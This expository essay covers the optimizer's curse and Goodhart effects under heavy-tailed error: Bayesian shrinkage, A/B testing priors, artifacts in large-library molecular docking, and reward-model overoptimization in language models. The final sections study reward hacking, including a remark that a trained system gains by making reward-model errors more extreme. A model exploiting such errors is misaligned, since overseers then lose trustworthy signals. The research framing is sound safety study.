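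Some estimates are unbiased in a sense that avoids the curse. Suppose a study measures the short-term effects of a health programme perfectly but leaves out the long-term effects, which average zero whatever the short-term effects are. Programmes with an estimate of 4 then have an average true value of 4, so picking the highest estimate leads to no disappointment on average. *How much do you believe your results?* (Neyman, 2023) contrasts this with the usual kind of unbiased estimate, for which programmes with a true value of 4 have an average *estimate* of 4.

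### Correcting the estimate

The remedy that Smith and Winkler propose is to combine each estimate with a *prior*, the distribution of true values that the chooser expects before seeing any estimates. Suppose the prior is normal with mean m and standard deviation τ, and the error is independent and normal with standard deviation σ. The regression line for normal parts then gives the expected true value after an estimate of u:

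corrected estimate = m + B·(u − m), where B = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

The factor B is between 0 and 1, so the correction pulls every estimate towards the prior mean, more strongly when the error is larger. This is called *shrinkage*. In the example with three worthless options, the true values don't vary, so τ and B are both 0 and the correction moves every estimate all the way to the prior mean.

If the prior is right, the corrected estimate of the winner is right on average, however many options there were. Each option's corrected estimate is its expected true value given everything the chooser has seen. The estimates she has seen also determine which option wins, so she learns nothing new from seeing which one won, and the winner's expected true value is still its corrected estimate. This holds for every possible set of estimates, so it also holds on average. The next table shows the result for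 m = 0 and τ = σ = 1, where B is one half.

| Options compared | Highest estimate | Corrected estimate | True value of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 30 | 2.89 | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 3.44 |

If the chooser sets the prior mean m one point too high in this example, every corrected estimate is half a point too high, whether she compares three options or a million. A mistake about the prior's spread, τ, matters more in a larger search. If she believes that τ is 2 when it is 1, she uses a B of 0.8 and overestimates the winner's value by 0.36 with three options and by 2.1 with a million.

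When all the estimates are equally reliable, the correction doesn't change their order, so she should pick the same option as before. The correction matters only for decisions that depend on the winner's actual value, such as what to pay for it or whether to take any of the options.

### When some estimates are less reliable than others

When some estimates are less reliable than others, the option with the highest estimate may not be the best one. Suppose the better options are each truly worth 5 and their estimates have a standard error of 1, while the worse options are each worth 4 and their estimates have a standard error of 2. Estimates above 7 are then about three times as common among the worse options, and estimates above 8 are about 17 times as common. With a thousand options of each kind, the highest estimate averages 10.5 among the worse options and 8.2 among the better ones, so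 the winner is almost always a worse option. Adding more options makes this mistake more likely.

Neyman works through a case where the options also differ within each kind. A government runs trials of two thousand health interventions whose true quality is standard normal. Half the trials have a standard error of 1, so B is 0.5. The other half have a standard error of 3, so B is 0.1, and a result of 10 implies an expected quality of just 1. The ten best results all come from the noisy trials, but after correction the ten best almost certainly come from the accurate ones.

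Neyman then makes the interventions in the noisy trials better by one standard deviation on average. The intervention with the highest corrected estimate still usually comes from the accurate trials, because the noisy results do little to show which interventions are best. The highest corrected estimate averages about 2.3 among a thousand accurate trials and 2.0 among a thousand noisy ones.

It's harder to correct an estimate if nobody knows how reliable it is. If Neyman's two sets of trials are mixed together without labels, a high result is evidence of a good intervention but also of a noisy trial.

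| Result | Chance that the trial was accurate | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 0.36 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.60 |
| 2.6 | 37% | 0.64 |
| 4.5 | 4% | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0% | 1.00 |

Expected quality falls as the result rises from 2.6 to 4.5, and doesn't pass its earlier peak until the result reaches about 6.4.

Denrell and Liu (2012), in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, apply this kind of reasoning to success in general. *A normative theory of luck* explains that, in their model, exceptional success tends to occur where success makes further success more likely. Early luck can then outweigh merit, so the most successful people may be less able than those who did slightly less well.

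A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that half of all players are skilled and win each round with probability 0.7, while the others win with probability 0.3. Each plays ten rounds. For half the players in each group, the rounds are independent, and for the other half, the result of the first round repeats in every later round. Players with nine wins must have played independent rounds, and nearly all of them are skilled. Most players with ten wins won the first round and had that result repeated, so only about 71% of them are skilled, compared with 84% of players with six wins.

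Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) find a related pattern when a population goes through selection. The average skill of the survivors can rise and then fall, even when skill is unrelated to how much risk people take.

### Should anyone believe an extreme estimate?

Neyman then treats each trial's standard error as unknown, with a lognormal distribution that puts most values between 1 and 3. Expected quality now peaks at 0.57, for a result of 2.8, and keeps falling as results increase beyond that, so no result can raise an intervention's expected quality into the top quarter. Each trial's error is still normal given its standard error, but averaging over possible standard errors produces a heavy tail, because an enormous result is best explained by a very noisy trial.

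If the prior has the heavy tail instead, an extreme estimate is believable. Given an estimate of u, the probability density of an error w is proportional to

f_W(w)·f_V(u − w),

where f_W and f_V are the densities of the error and of the true value. A power-law f_V is nearly flat far from its centre, so when u is very large, f_V(u − w) is almost the same for every error of ordinary size. If the error is also light-tailed, its distribution is then almost what it was before anyone saw the estimate, and averages about zero. The true value is therefore close to u. If the two densities change places, the *true value* keeps roughly its prior distribution, as in the limit theorem for heavy-tailed error, and the estimate reveals almost nothing about it.

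Philip Dawid gave conditions for this behaviour in 1973, and Anthony O'Hagan later extended the analysis to conflicts between several sources of information. *Approximate Behavior of the Posterior Distribution for a Large Observation* (Meeden and Isaacson, 1977) shows that, under some further conditions, the updated distribution is approximately normal around its peak for one-parameter families of light-tailed distributions such as the normal.

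The next table gives the expected true value for three combinations. The normal distributions have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the heavy-tailed ones are Student t-distributions with three degrees of freedom.

| Estimate | Normal prior, normal error | Heavy-tailed prior, normal error | Normal prior, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 0.8 |
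| 10 | 5.0 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 50 | 99.96 | 0.04 |

The tails make little difference for an estimate of 2, but for an estimate of 10 they determine whether to believe nearly all of it or almost none. If the true value and the error have the same heavy-tailed distribution, the expected true value is again half the estimate, although the true value is usually close to either the whole estimate or zero.

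Commenters on Neyman's post disagree about which combination of quality and error distributions describes health interventions. Karthik Tadepalli argues that quality has a much fatter tail than a normal distribution, while a trial's error is close to normal because it is an average over many participants. If the best intervention is ten standard deviations above the mean, ordinary error hardly matters. Neyman replies that the error may be normal, but nobody is sure of its standard deviation, because much of the error in messy real-world studies comes from the method and the circumstances.

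Tadepalli seems right about large, well-run trials, where the data give a good estimate of the standard error. His argument does not apply to estimates that multiply several guessed quantities, such as the number of people affected, the chance of success and the benefit per person. The errors then multiply too, so their distribution tends to be roughly lognormal.

### Fat tails in online experiments

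Large internet companies have enough past results from A/B tests to estimate the prior. These tests show some users a changed version of a product and other users the old version. In *A/B Testing*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018) analysed about 1,500 such experiments at Microsoft's search engine Bing. They modelled the true effects with a Student t-distribution and estimated that its degrees of freedom, which play the same role as the Pareto index α, were between one and two. This implies an infinite variance.

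A follow-up overview, *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019), uses a prior close to the Bing estimates, with 1.309 degrees of freedom and a scale of 0.0030% of a key performance measure. A typical test has 20 million users and a standard error of 0.0224%, over seven times that scale. The researchers calculate how good a result must be to justify a change with a given cost, and these thresholds also show how much of each result to believe.

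| Estimated gain | In standard errors | Corrected, fat-tailed prior | Corrected, normal prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.011% | 0.47 | 0 | 0.003% |
| 0.054% | 2.39 | 0.010% | 0.021% |
| 0.081% | 3.61 | 0.050% | 0.031% |

The normal prior in the last column roughly matches the mean and variance of the Bing data, and its correction keeps about 40% of any result. The fat-tailed prior keeps less than a fifth of a result that comfortably passes the usual significance test, but over 60% of a result of 3.61 standard errors. Someone who wrongly assumed a normal prior would therefore overrate modest successes and underrate the rare large ones.

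The tail also determines how to divide users among tests. The 2018 paper finds that the best division depends on whether the average cube of the true effect is finite, which for a power-law tail means an α above 3. A rough calculation shows why. A test with n users has a standard error s proportional to 1/√n, so only ideas with a true effect well above s stand out. With a Pareto tail, such ideas contribute an average gain proportional to s^(1−α), or equivalently to n^((α−1)/2).

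If α is above 3, this exponent is above 1. Doubling the size of a small test then more than doubles its value, and a company does best with a few large tests. If α is below 3, small tests have diminishing returns from the start. With α = 1.31, the exponent is about 0.15, so doubling the users in each test adds only about 11% to each test's value. Testing twice as many ideas, each on half as many users, would add about 80% to the total value.

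Azevedo and colleagues therefore conclude that Bing's tests are larger than they need to be, and that testing more ideas would raise profits almost in proportion. They say Bing could run 20% more experiments just by not screening ideas before testing them. Their model assumes that the extra ideas come from the same distribution as those already tested, so the gain would be smaller if the screening removes mostly bad ideas. A later version, *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (2019), keeps the conclusion that the best way to experiment depends on whether most gains come from typical ideas or from rare large successes.

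A company doesn't always have to describe the prior explicitly. If all tests have the same normal error, with standard deviation σ, a result known as Tweedie's formula gives

corrected estimate = u + σ²·(slope of ln m at u),

where m is the density of the *estimates* across past tests. If few past tests had results slightly higher than u and many had results slightly lower, the slope is steeply negative and the correction is large. The formula needs a good estimate of m near u, though, and extreme results are by definition scarce.

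### The objection that nobody has the prior

Muehlhauser (2011) calls the Bayesian solution "rather straightforward" in *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*. Christian Smith, a former analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell, disagrees in *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*. A wrong-way reduction, the writer David Chapman’s term, replaces a hard problem with a simple method that needs something we don't have. For the optimizer's curse, we don't have the prior. Smith accepts that the correction may work well for an organisation that, like Bing, has many past estimates and accurate measurements of their outcomes. But most charities have never had their impact measured rigorously, and many of the causes that interest donors are new.

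Smith's example is GiveWell's case for treating children for parasitic worms, which depends on follow-ups to a single study in a place where infections were much heavier than in the areas most programmes serve today. He also rejects two substitutes for data. He argues that treating all possibilities as equally likely turns ignorance into a claim about frequencies. GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky proposes using intuition as the prior. Smith replies that if Karnofsky could describe that prior well enough to use it, he could also do the formal calculation that he says is rarely reasonable. Smith recommends comparing several models and favouring options that look good under most of them, while learning more and testing models where results come quickly.

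One reply is that taking an estimate at face value also amounts to using a prior. B equals 1 only if τ is infinite, so a chooser who makes no correction acts as if true values could be any size. That is surely a worse assumption than a rough guess at τ. Critics of the essay also point out that Smith's alternative has its own curse. If a chooser picks the option that looks good under the most models, the winner will tend to be one whose models happened to overestimate its value.

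The chooser may also need less information than a full prior. Suppose one option has an estimate of 10 with a standard error of 3, and another an estimate of 3 with a standard error of 1. If the prior is normal with mean zero, the first option is better only if τ is above 1.56, so she doesn't need to know τ more exactly than that. But this calculation assumes normal tails, and the earlier table shows that this assumption matters a lot when an estimate is extreme. Even a fair amount of data about ordinary options may not settle the shape of the tail. Smith's objection is therefore strongest after a large search, when the winning estimate is far out in the tail.

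GiveWell replied that it had looked for a suitable numerical adjustment and found nothing promising. It relied instead on closer scrutiny. For example, one of its advisers independently assessed the evidence on worms, and it funded research that might prove its conclusion wrong.

Fresh evidence can correct the estimate without a prior, which GiveWell doesn't mention in its reply. If the chooser estimates the winner's value again using new data with independent and unbiased errors, the new estimate is right on average because she did not use it to select the winner. A company can get the same benefit by splitting each experiment's data in two, choosing the winner with one half and estimating its value from the other. This doesn't help if both estimates share a mistake, such as a wrong assumption about how heavy the infections are, or if nobody can measure an option's results in time.

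## Choosing a model of the option space and checking it against data

We can find out what the winner is worth by measuring it again. But to predict what a search a thousand times larger would find, we need a model of the whole option space, and two plausible models can give opposite predictions.

### Which options count

Suppose a tenant's score is V plus closeness to the station, measured as 1 divided by the distance. If flats lie evenly across the town, the share of them within a distance r of the station is proportional to r², so closeness has a power-law tail with α = 2. If she lists only flats on the one road through the station, the share is proportional to r, so α = 1.

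Let V be independent of closeness, with a Pareto tail index of 2.5. As the list gets longer, expected V returns to its unselected average if V's index exceeds W's by more than 1, by Kwa and colleagues' theorem on heavy-tailed remainders. The difference is 1.5 on the road, so this happens there. Across the town the difference is only 0.5, and expected V grows without limit. The tenant uses the same score in both cases, so the tail of W depends on the list as well as on the score.

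Chemists have changed their lists just as drastically. *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries* (Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet, 2023) compares 3.5 million molecules that suppliers had in stock with 3.1 billion that they could make to order. Of the molecules in stock, 0.42% were nearly identical to a drug, a metabolite or a natural product, about 19,000 times the share among those made to order (0.000022%). Many chemists, including Irwin and Shoichet, had argued that drug searches succeed because the lists favour such molecules. Searches of the made-to-order lists succeeded anyway, which nobody could have learned from the in-stock lists.

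### The scale of value

If the score is the product of two independent lognormal quantities, V and W, its logarithm is a sum of two normal quantities, so the concomitant formula applies. In the best of a million options, ln V averages 3.44, and V is typically about 31. If the score is instead the sum V + W, one part makes up nearly all of it, so V is about 150 in half of all searches and about 1 in the other half.

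The theorems about tails apply on the scale where V and W add up. Taking the logarithm of the total does not change which option is highest, and ln(V + W) does not split into ln V + ln W. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) points out that best-of-n selection depends on scores only through their ranks. An increasing transformation of the score, such as the logarithm, can therefore make its tail look light or heavy without changing the winner.

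A penalty on KL divergence does depend on the scale, because the best distribution multiplies each option's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(λU). If U is lognormal, this factor has an infinite average for every positive λ. Replacing U with ln U turns the factor into U^λ, whose average is always finite. Kwa and colleagues note that rescaling can be harmless when the score was never the true aim. For example, researchers who train programs on Atari games commonly clip each change in the score to between −1 and 1.

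### Splitting the score into parts

A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* finds its assumption that V and W are independent implausible. People usually worry about a score because it works in ordinary cases and fails in unusual ones. For example, a smile normally indicates a happy person, but not in a world with far more lifelike dolls than people.

The essay gives another reason to expect dependence, which is that complicated plans tend to have larger effects and be harder to judge. It adds that some excellent plans may be easier to judge, as a formal proof is. This would not necessarily improve the results of selection, since the sound meter that made errors only on ordinary flats gave worse results under strict selection than one that made errors on all flats.

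Errors can also grow in proportion to the size of V. Gui and colleagues consider a score of V·(1 + ε), where ε is normal. If V ranges from −2 to 1, a large enough search ends with a V near −2, because the worst options have the largest errors. They also simulated normal errors whose spread rose or fell with V, using up to 512 options. When the spread rose with V, selection kept helping in all six settings. When the spread fell with V, expected V eventually declined in four of the six settings, and in the worst case it ended below that of a random pick. In one of those four settings, the score still had a rank accuracy of 83%, so a test of how well it ordered typical options would have given little sign of the problem.

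For best-of-n selection, nobody needs to split the score at all. Let Q(r) be the average V of options that outscore a share r of the reference distribution. The winner's rank has density n·r^(n−1), so

expected V of the winner = ∫ Q(r)·n·r^(n−1) dr, with r running from 0 to 1.

The curve Q contains everything that matters about V and W. Gui and colleagues prove that, as n grows, expected V changes direction no more often than Q does. If Q rises throughout, adding options never lowers expected V. If Q rises and then falls, expected V has at most one peak.

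Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, also don't use W. They study questions with a checkable answer, where V is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and treat selection as a contest between the best-scoring right and wrong answers. Going from one answer to two helps if a right answer outscores a wrong one more than half the time. For large n, the selected answer comes from the group whose scores have the heavier upper tail.

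Suppose half of all answers are right. The scores of right answers are normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and those of wrong answers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.3.

| Answers drawn | Chance that the winner is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 15 | 71% |
| 259 | 64% |
| 3,000 | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 14% |

The row for 259 answers comes from a formula by Yano and colleagues for roughly where the best wrong score catches up with the best right one:

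exp((difference in means)² / (2·(difference in standard deviations)²)).

They do not claim that this is the best number to draw, and in the example the success rate peaks much earlier. The formula is also extremely sensitive to the standard deviation of the wrong answers' scores. It gives about 270,000 if that standard deviation is 1.2, and 23 if it is 1.4. Yano and colleagues propose to estimate the standard deviations for each question by fitting two normal curves to the scores, without knowing which answers are right. Even someone who knew which were right would need many answers, because the standard deviation estimated from 16 wrong ones has a standard error of 0.23.

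### The search process

Two searches with the same KL divergence from the reference distribution can reach very different scores. Suppose P(U > x) = e^(−√x). The best of a million options averages 209, with a KL divergence of 12.8 nats, but a chooser who may pick any distribution within 12.8 nats can make the average as high as she likes. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) gives the general result that, for tails that fall at least as fast as e^(−x^θ), up to scale, the average best-of-n score grows no faster than (ln n)^(1/θ). It concludes that best-of-n selection avoids the severe form of catastrophic Goodhart. This is right about the score, but V can still decline, as it did after an initial rise in the best-of-n simulations of Kwa and colleagues with lognormal errors.

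Whether V rises also depends on the form of the penalty. Kwa and colleagues expect that training with a fixed penalty weight would probably increase both the score and the KL divergence, so V could also rise. If the trainer instead holds the KL divergence fixed and the error is heavy-tailed, they think V would probably stay near its unselected average. A system that already earns a high score from rare, extreme errors gains more by making those errors more extreme than by maintaining the quality of its other answers.

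Step-by-step improvement differs from both. In the example with 100 choices worth plus or minus one, suppose that one option in a million, scattered at random, has a flaw that adds 1,000 to its score. Ten million random draws include about ten flawed options, and the best of these has the highest score, with a V of about 15. Someone who starts from any option and tries changing each choice once, keeping the changes that raise the score, looks at only 101 options. She almost always finishes with a V of 100 and comes across a flawed option about once in 10,000 searches.

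If small steps lead towards the errors, though, the same kind of search can reach options that random draws never would. Kwa and colleagues found their high-scoring text for Starling 7B-alpha in 1,000 rounds of small changes. A language model writing at random would need about 10^582 attempts to produce that text.

### Whether the search reaches the limit

Any finite list has a largest W, and the options at the top can differ from those a limit theorem describes. In the earlier case, V was uniform between 0 and 1, W was Pareto with α = 3, U and V had a correlation of 0.9, and expected V fell back towards 0.50. Now suppose the list contains no W above 10.

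| Options kept | Expected V |
|---|---|
| top 12% | 0.89 |
| top 1% | 0.77 |
| one in 90,000 | 0.55 |
| one in 6 million | 0.84 |
| one in 160 million | 0.97 |

The highest possible total is 11, and an option can approach it only if both parts are near their maximum. The theorem for unlimited W describes a search of 90,000 options fairly well but a search of 160 million very badly.

A search can also be too small for the theorem to apply in practice. In simulations with a bounded V, Gui and colleagues drew errors from Student t-distributions, all of which have heavy tails. With six or fewer degrees of freedom, expected V had started to fall by 512 options at every correlation they tried. With thirty, it was still rising. They show that expected V returns to the average like n^(−1/ν), where ν is the number of degrees of freedom. By this measure, 512 options with ν = 2.5 correspond to about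 3 × 10^32 options with ν = 30. No one could search that many options, so in practice errors with ν = 30 behave like light-tailed ones.

### Estimating a tail

The simplest check is a *quantile plot*, which shows each data value against the value that a chosen distribution predicts for its rank. A good fit gives a straight line. If the chosen distribution is exponential, the plot bends upward at the right end when the data have a heavy tail and downward when their tail is lighter than exponential.

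The *Hill estimator* assumes a power law and estimates its index, α. If X is Pareto and exceeds t, then ln(X/t) has an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. The estimator therefore divides each of the k largest values by the (k+1)th largest and averages the logarithms of these ratios. The average estimates 1/α, with a standard error of about 1/(α√k). With k = 100 and a true α of 3, the estimate of α will usually fall between 2.5 and 3.8.

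A small k gives a noisy estimate, but *Best-of-Tails* (2026) warns that a large k includes ordinary values that do not follow the power law. The estimate also depends on where the scale has its zero. For the top 1% of a standard normal distribution, the estimated index is about 8. Adding 10 points to every score raises it to about 37, although the shape of the tail is the same. This is a problem for learned scores, whose zero is often arbitrary. *Best-of-Tails* uses scores between 0 and 1, which cannot have a heavy tail, so it applies the estimator to 1/(1 − score). The resulting index describes how scores cluster near 1.

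A third method fits a curve to the *excesses* over a high threshold. For most common distributions, the chance that an excess is greater than y is approximately

(1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ),

where β is a scale. A positive ξ means a power law with α = 1/ξ, a negative ξ means that the values have an upper limit, and as ξ approaches zero the curve becomes exponential. These cases correspond to the three limiting families for the maximum. Normal and lognormal tails both have a ξ of zero in the limit, so a perfect estimate of ξ would still not show whether W is light-tailed or subexponential.

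In practice, the estimate is far from perfect. The Hill estimator gives an index of 2.95 when applied to the top 1% of a lognormal distribution. The next table compares the lognormal with a power law that has this index and the same starting point.

| Exceeded by one option in | Lognormal | Fitted power law |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 41 | 49 |
| 1,000,000 | 116 | 232 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 403 | 2,410 |

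Someone with 10,000 data points could hardly tell the two models apart, because the average logarithm of the ten largest values would differ by about 0.08 between them, with a standard error of more than 0.1. Yet their predictions differ by a factor of two for the millionth option and a factor of six for the billionth.

Data from the bulk are even less informative about V. Gui and colleagues prove that altering Q only in the top share δ of ranks changes the expected V of the best of n options by at most nδ times the range of V. If the score goes wrong only in the top ten-millionth, a trial with 10,000 options will show an effect of at most 0.1% of that range. With 100 million options, the same defect determines the result almost every time. Gui and colleagues therefore advise against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the number of options tested.

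They do suggest one way to isolate the error, by plotting the scores of answers known to be wrong. These answers all have the same V, so their scores differ only because of W.

### Growing libraries of molecules

Drug researchers can examine the far tail because scoring a molecule takes much less work than measuring its true value. A *docking* program estimates how well a molecule fits into a protein. In one of the large searches by Lyu and colleagues, this took about two seconds of processor time per molecule. To learn whether a molecule really binds, chemists have to make it and test it. Researchers can therefore score a billion molecules and test a few hundred of those with the best scores.

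Lyu and colleagues docked up to about 1.7 billion molecules against each of three receptors, then drew random subsets of increasing size. The scores of the top 5,000 molecules improved by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in library size, as they would if the score distribution had an exponential tail. A normal tail would be hard to rule out by eye, because its gains shrink slowly. As the library grew from a million to a billion molecules, the score at rank 5,000 would improve by 0.71, 0.60 and then 0.53 standard deviations with each tenfold increase.

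The single best score rose faster than the rest because the molecules at the very top owed their scores to flaws in the scoring function. In the search of 1.3 billion molecules for one receptor, over 98% of the top 100 had hydrogen atoms in the wrong place. Such artifacts almost disappeared beyond the top 100,000. For another receptor, the main artifacts were molecules bent into strained shapes that they would hardly ever adopt.

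Lyu and colleagues explain the pattern with a calculation. If one molecule in 100,000 is an artifact that outscores every non-artifact, a library of a million contains 10 of them and a library of a billion contains 10,000. A chemist who tests the top 100 molecules wastes 10 tests on artifacts in the first library and all 100 in the second. The artifacts are again a rare class of options, and they are hard to anticipate because they are too rare to show up in small trials and differ from one protein to another.

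One remedy is to test molecules from a range of ranks. In the simulations by Lyu and colleagues, taking 20 molecules from each of five bands within the top million reduced the share of artifacts in large libraries from 100% to between 25% and 50%. Another is to score the leading molecules again by a different method, since an artifact would survive only if it scored well by both. *Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking* (2024), as described in Practical Fragments' *Catching virtual cheaters* (2024), tried this on 128 untested molecules with very high scores against AmpC, a bacterial enzyme. The second method flagged 39 as suspect, and none of these had any effect on the enzyme at the concentration tested, while 51 of the other 89 did. However, in earlier searches against nine proteins, the method would have discarded one potent molecule for each of three of the nine proteins.

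Larger libraries have nonetheless produced better molecules. *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* (Mailhot, Holland and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of tested molecules that worked against AmpC rose from 2% with a library of 99 million molecules to 25% with 1.7 billion and 37% with 13.2 billion. The rise from 2% to 25% is doubtful. *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025) compares libraries of the same two sizes and finds only a twofold improvement, perhaps because it counts successes differently. Only 44 molecules from the smaller library were tested, and the 2025 paper finds that success rates stabilize only after several hundred tests.

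The evidence for the second step is better. Of 187 high-scoring molecules from each library, 27 from the larger library were strong inhibitors, compared with 11 from the smaller one. Researchers filtered and inspected both sets before synthesis, so the results reflect both the scores and the human checks. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* likewise reports more potent molecules from a library of 2.6 billion than from one of 7 million, but researchers tested only 34 molecules from the smaller library.

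Larger libraries can produce both more successes and more artifacts at the top, because the two occur at different ranks. From searches against three proteins, Mailhot and colleagues conclude that selection works best at around the top one in 100,000, and that artifacts begin to appear within the top one in a million. In a library of 99 million, the top 100 molecules are at the edge of the range where artifacts appear. In a library of 13.2 billion they are deep inside it, and a chemist would have to skip about 13,000 molecules to avoid it.

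The search method also affected how often high scorers were potent. Mailhot and colleagues' method, ChemSTEP, docks a random sample, picks a varied set of high scorers, docks molecules similar to those, and repeats. It found about 80% of the high scorers after docking 0.15% of the library. The molecules it found first were more often potent than high scorers in general. Mailhot and colleagues suggest that large families of similar molecules, which such a search finds early, are more promising. If so, a good score is stronger evidence of potency when similar molecules also score well.

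### Reward models for language

Kwa and colleagues made an early attempt to measure the tails of the score distributions of reward models, the learned scoring functions used to train language models. They scored 30,000 sequences of random word fragments with two reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by the language model Llama 7B-chat.

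The small model's scores for random sequences looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores for written text. On the written text, the quantile plot against the exponential bent downward and the Hill estimate did not stabilize, both signs of a light tail. Starling's scores for random sequences were ambiguous. Their tail was heavier than normal, and the Hill estimate suggested a power law with an index of about 5, though it fluctuated. The apparent tail of Starling's scores therefore depended on the reference distribution. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the written text, which is closer to what a language model would produce.

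A light-tailed score U suggests that the error W is also light-tailed. If V and W are independent, V cannot cancel a heavy tail in W, so that tail would appear in U. But if they are dependent, they could offset each other. The sample of 16,000 texts also provides no evidence about events rarer than about one in 16,000.

Light-tailed error would not guarantee a good result either. Gao, Schulman and Hilton reported in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) that training too hard against a learned reward eventually lowers the true one. They also found that reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model step by step, uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n selection for the same amount of optimization. The drop in true reward seems to conflict with light tails, because V should keep rising if the error is light-tailed and independent of V. Kwa and colleagues think the error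 in these models depends on V. They also say that a better search might find heavy tails, or that the reward models in the earlier experiments might have had heavier-tailed errors than the public ones.

More recent work measures V directly, using questions with checkable answers. Gui and colleagues had a language model write 256 answers to each of a set of mathematics problems and scored them with four reward models. When the reward models saw both question and answer, choosing from more answers never produced a statistically clear decline in success rate. With the question removed, one reward model's success rate on the harder problems peaked at 4 answers and had fallen by six percentage points at 256. The decline disappeared when a placeholder replaced the question, so the unfamiliar format probably caused it, rather than the missing information.

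In public data covering five kinds of task and many reward models, Gui and colleagues found that declines were rare and occurred only in coding tasks. A statistic based on the top-scoring answers predicted where limiting the number of answers would help, but ordinary ranking accuracy predicted it about as well. These data have only 32 answers per question, so even the top-scoring answers are fairly ordinary, and a defect confined to the top one in 10,000 would barely affect either statistic.
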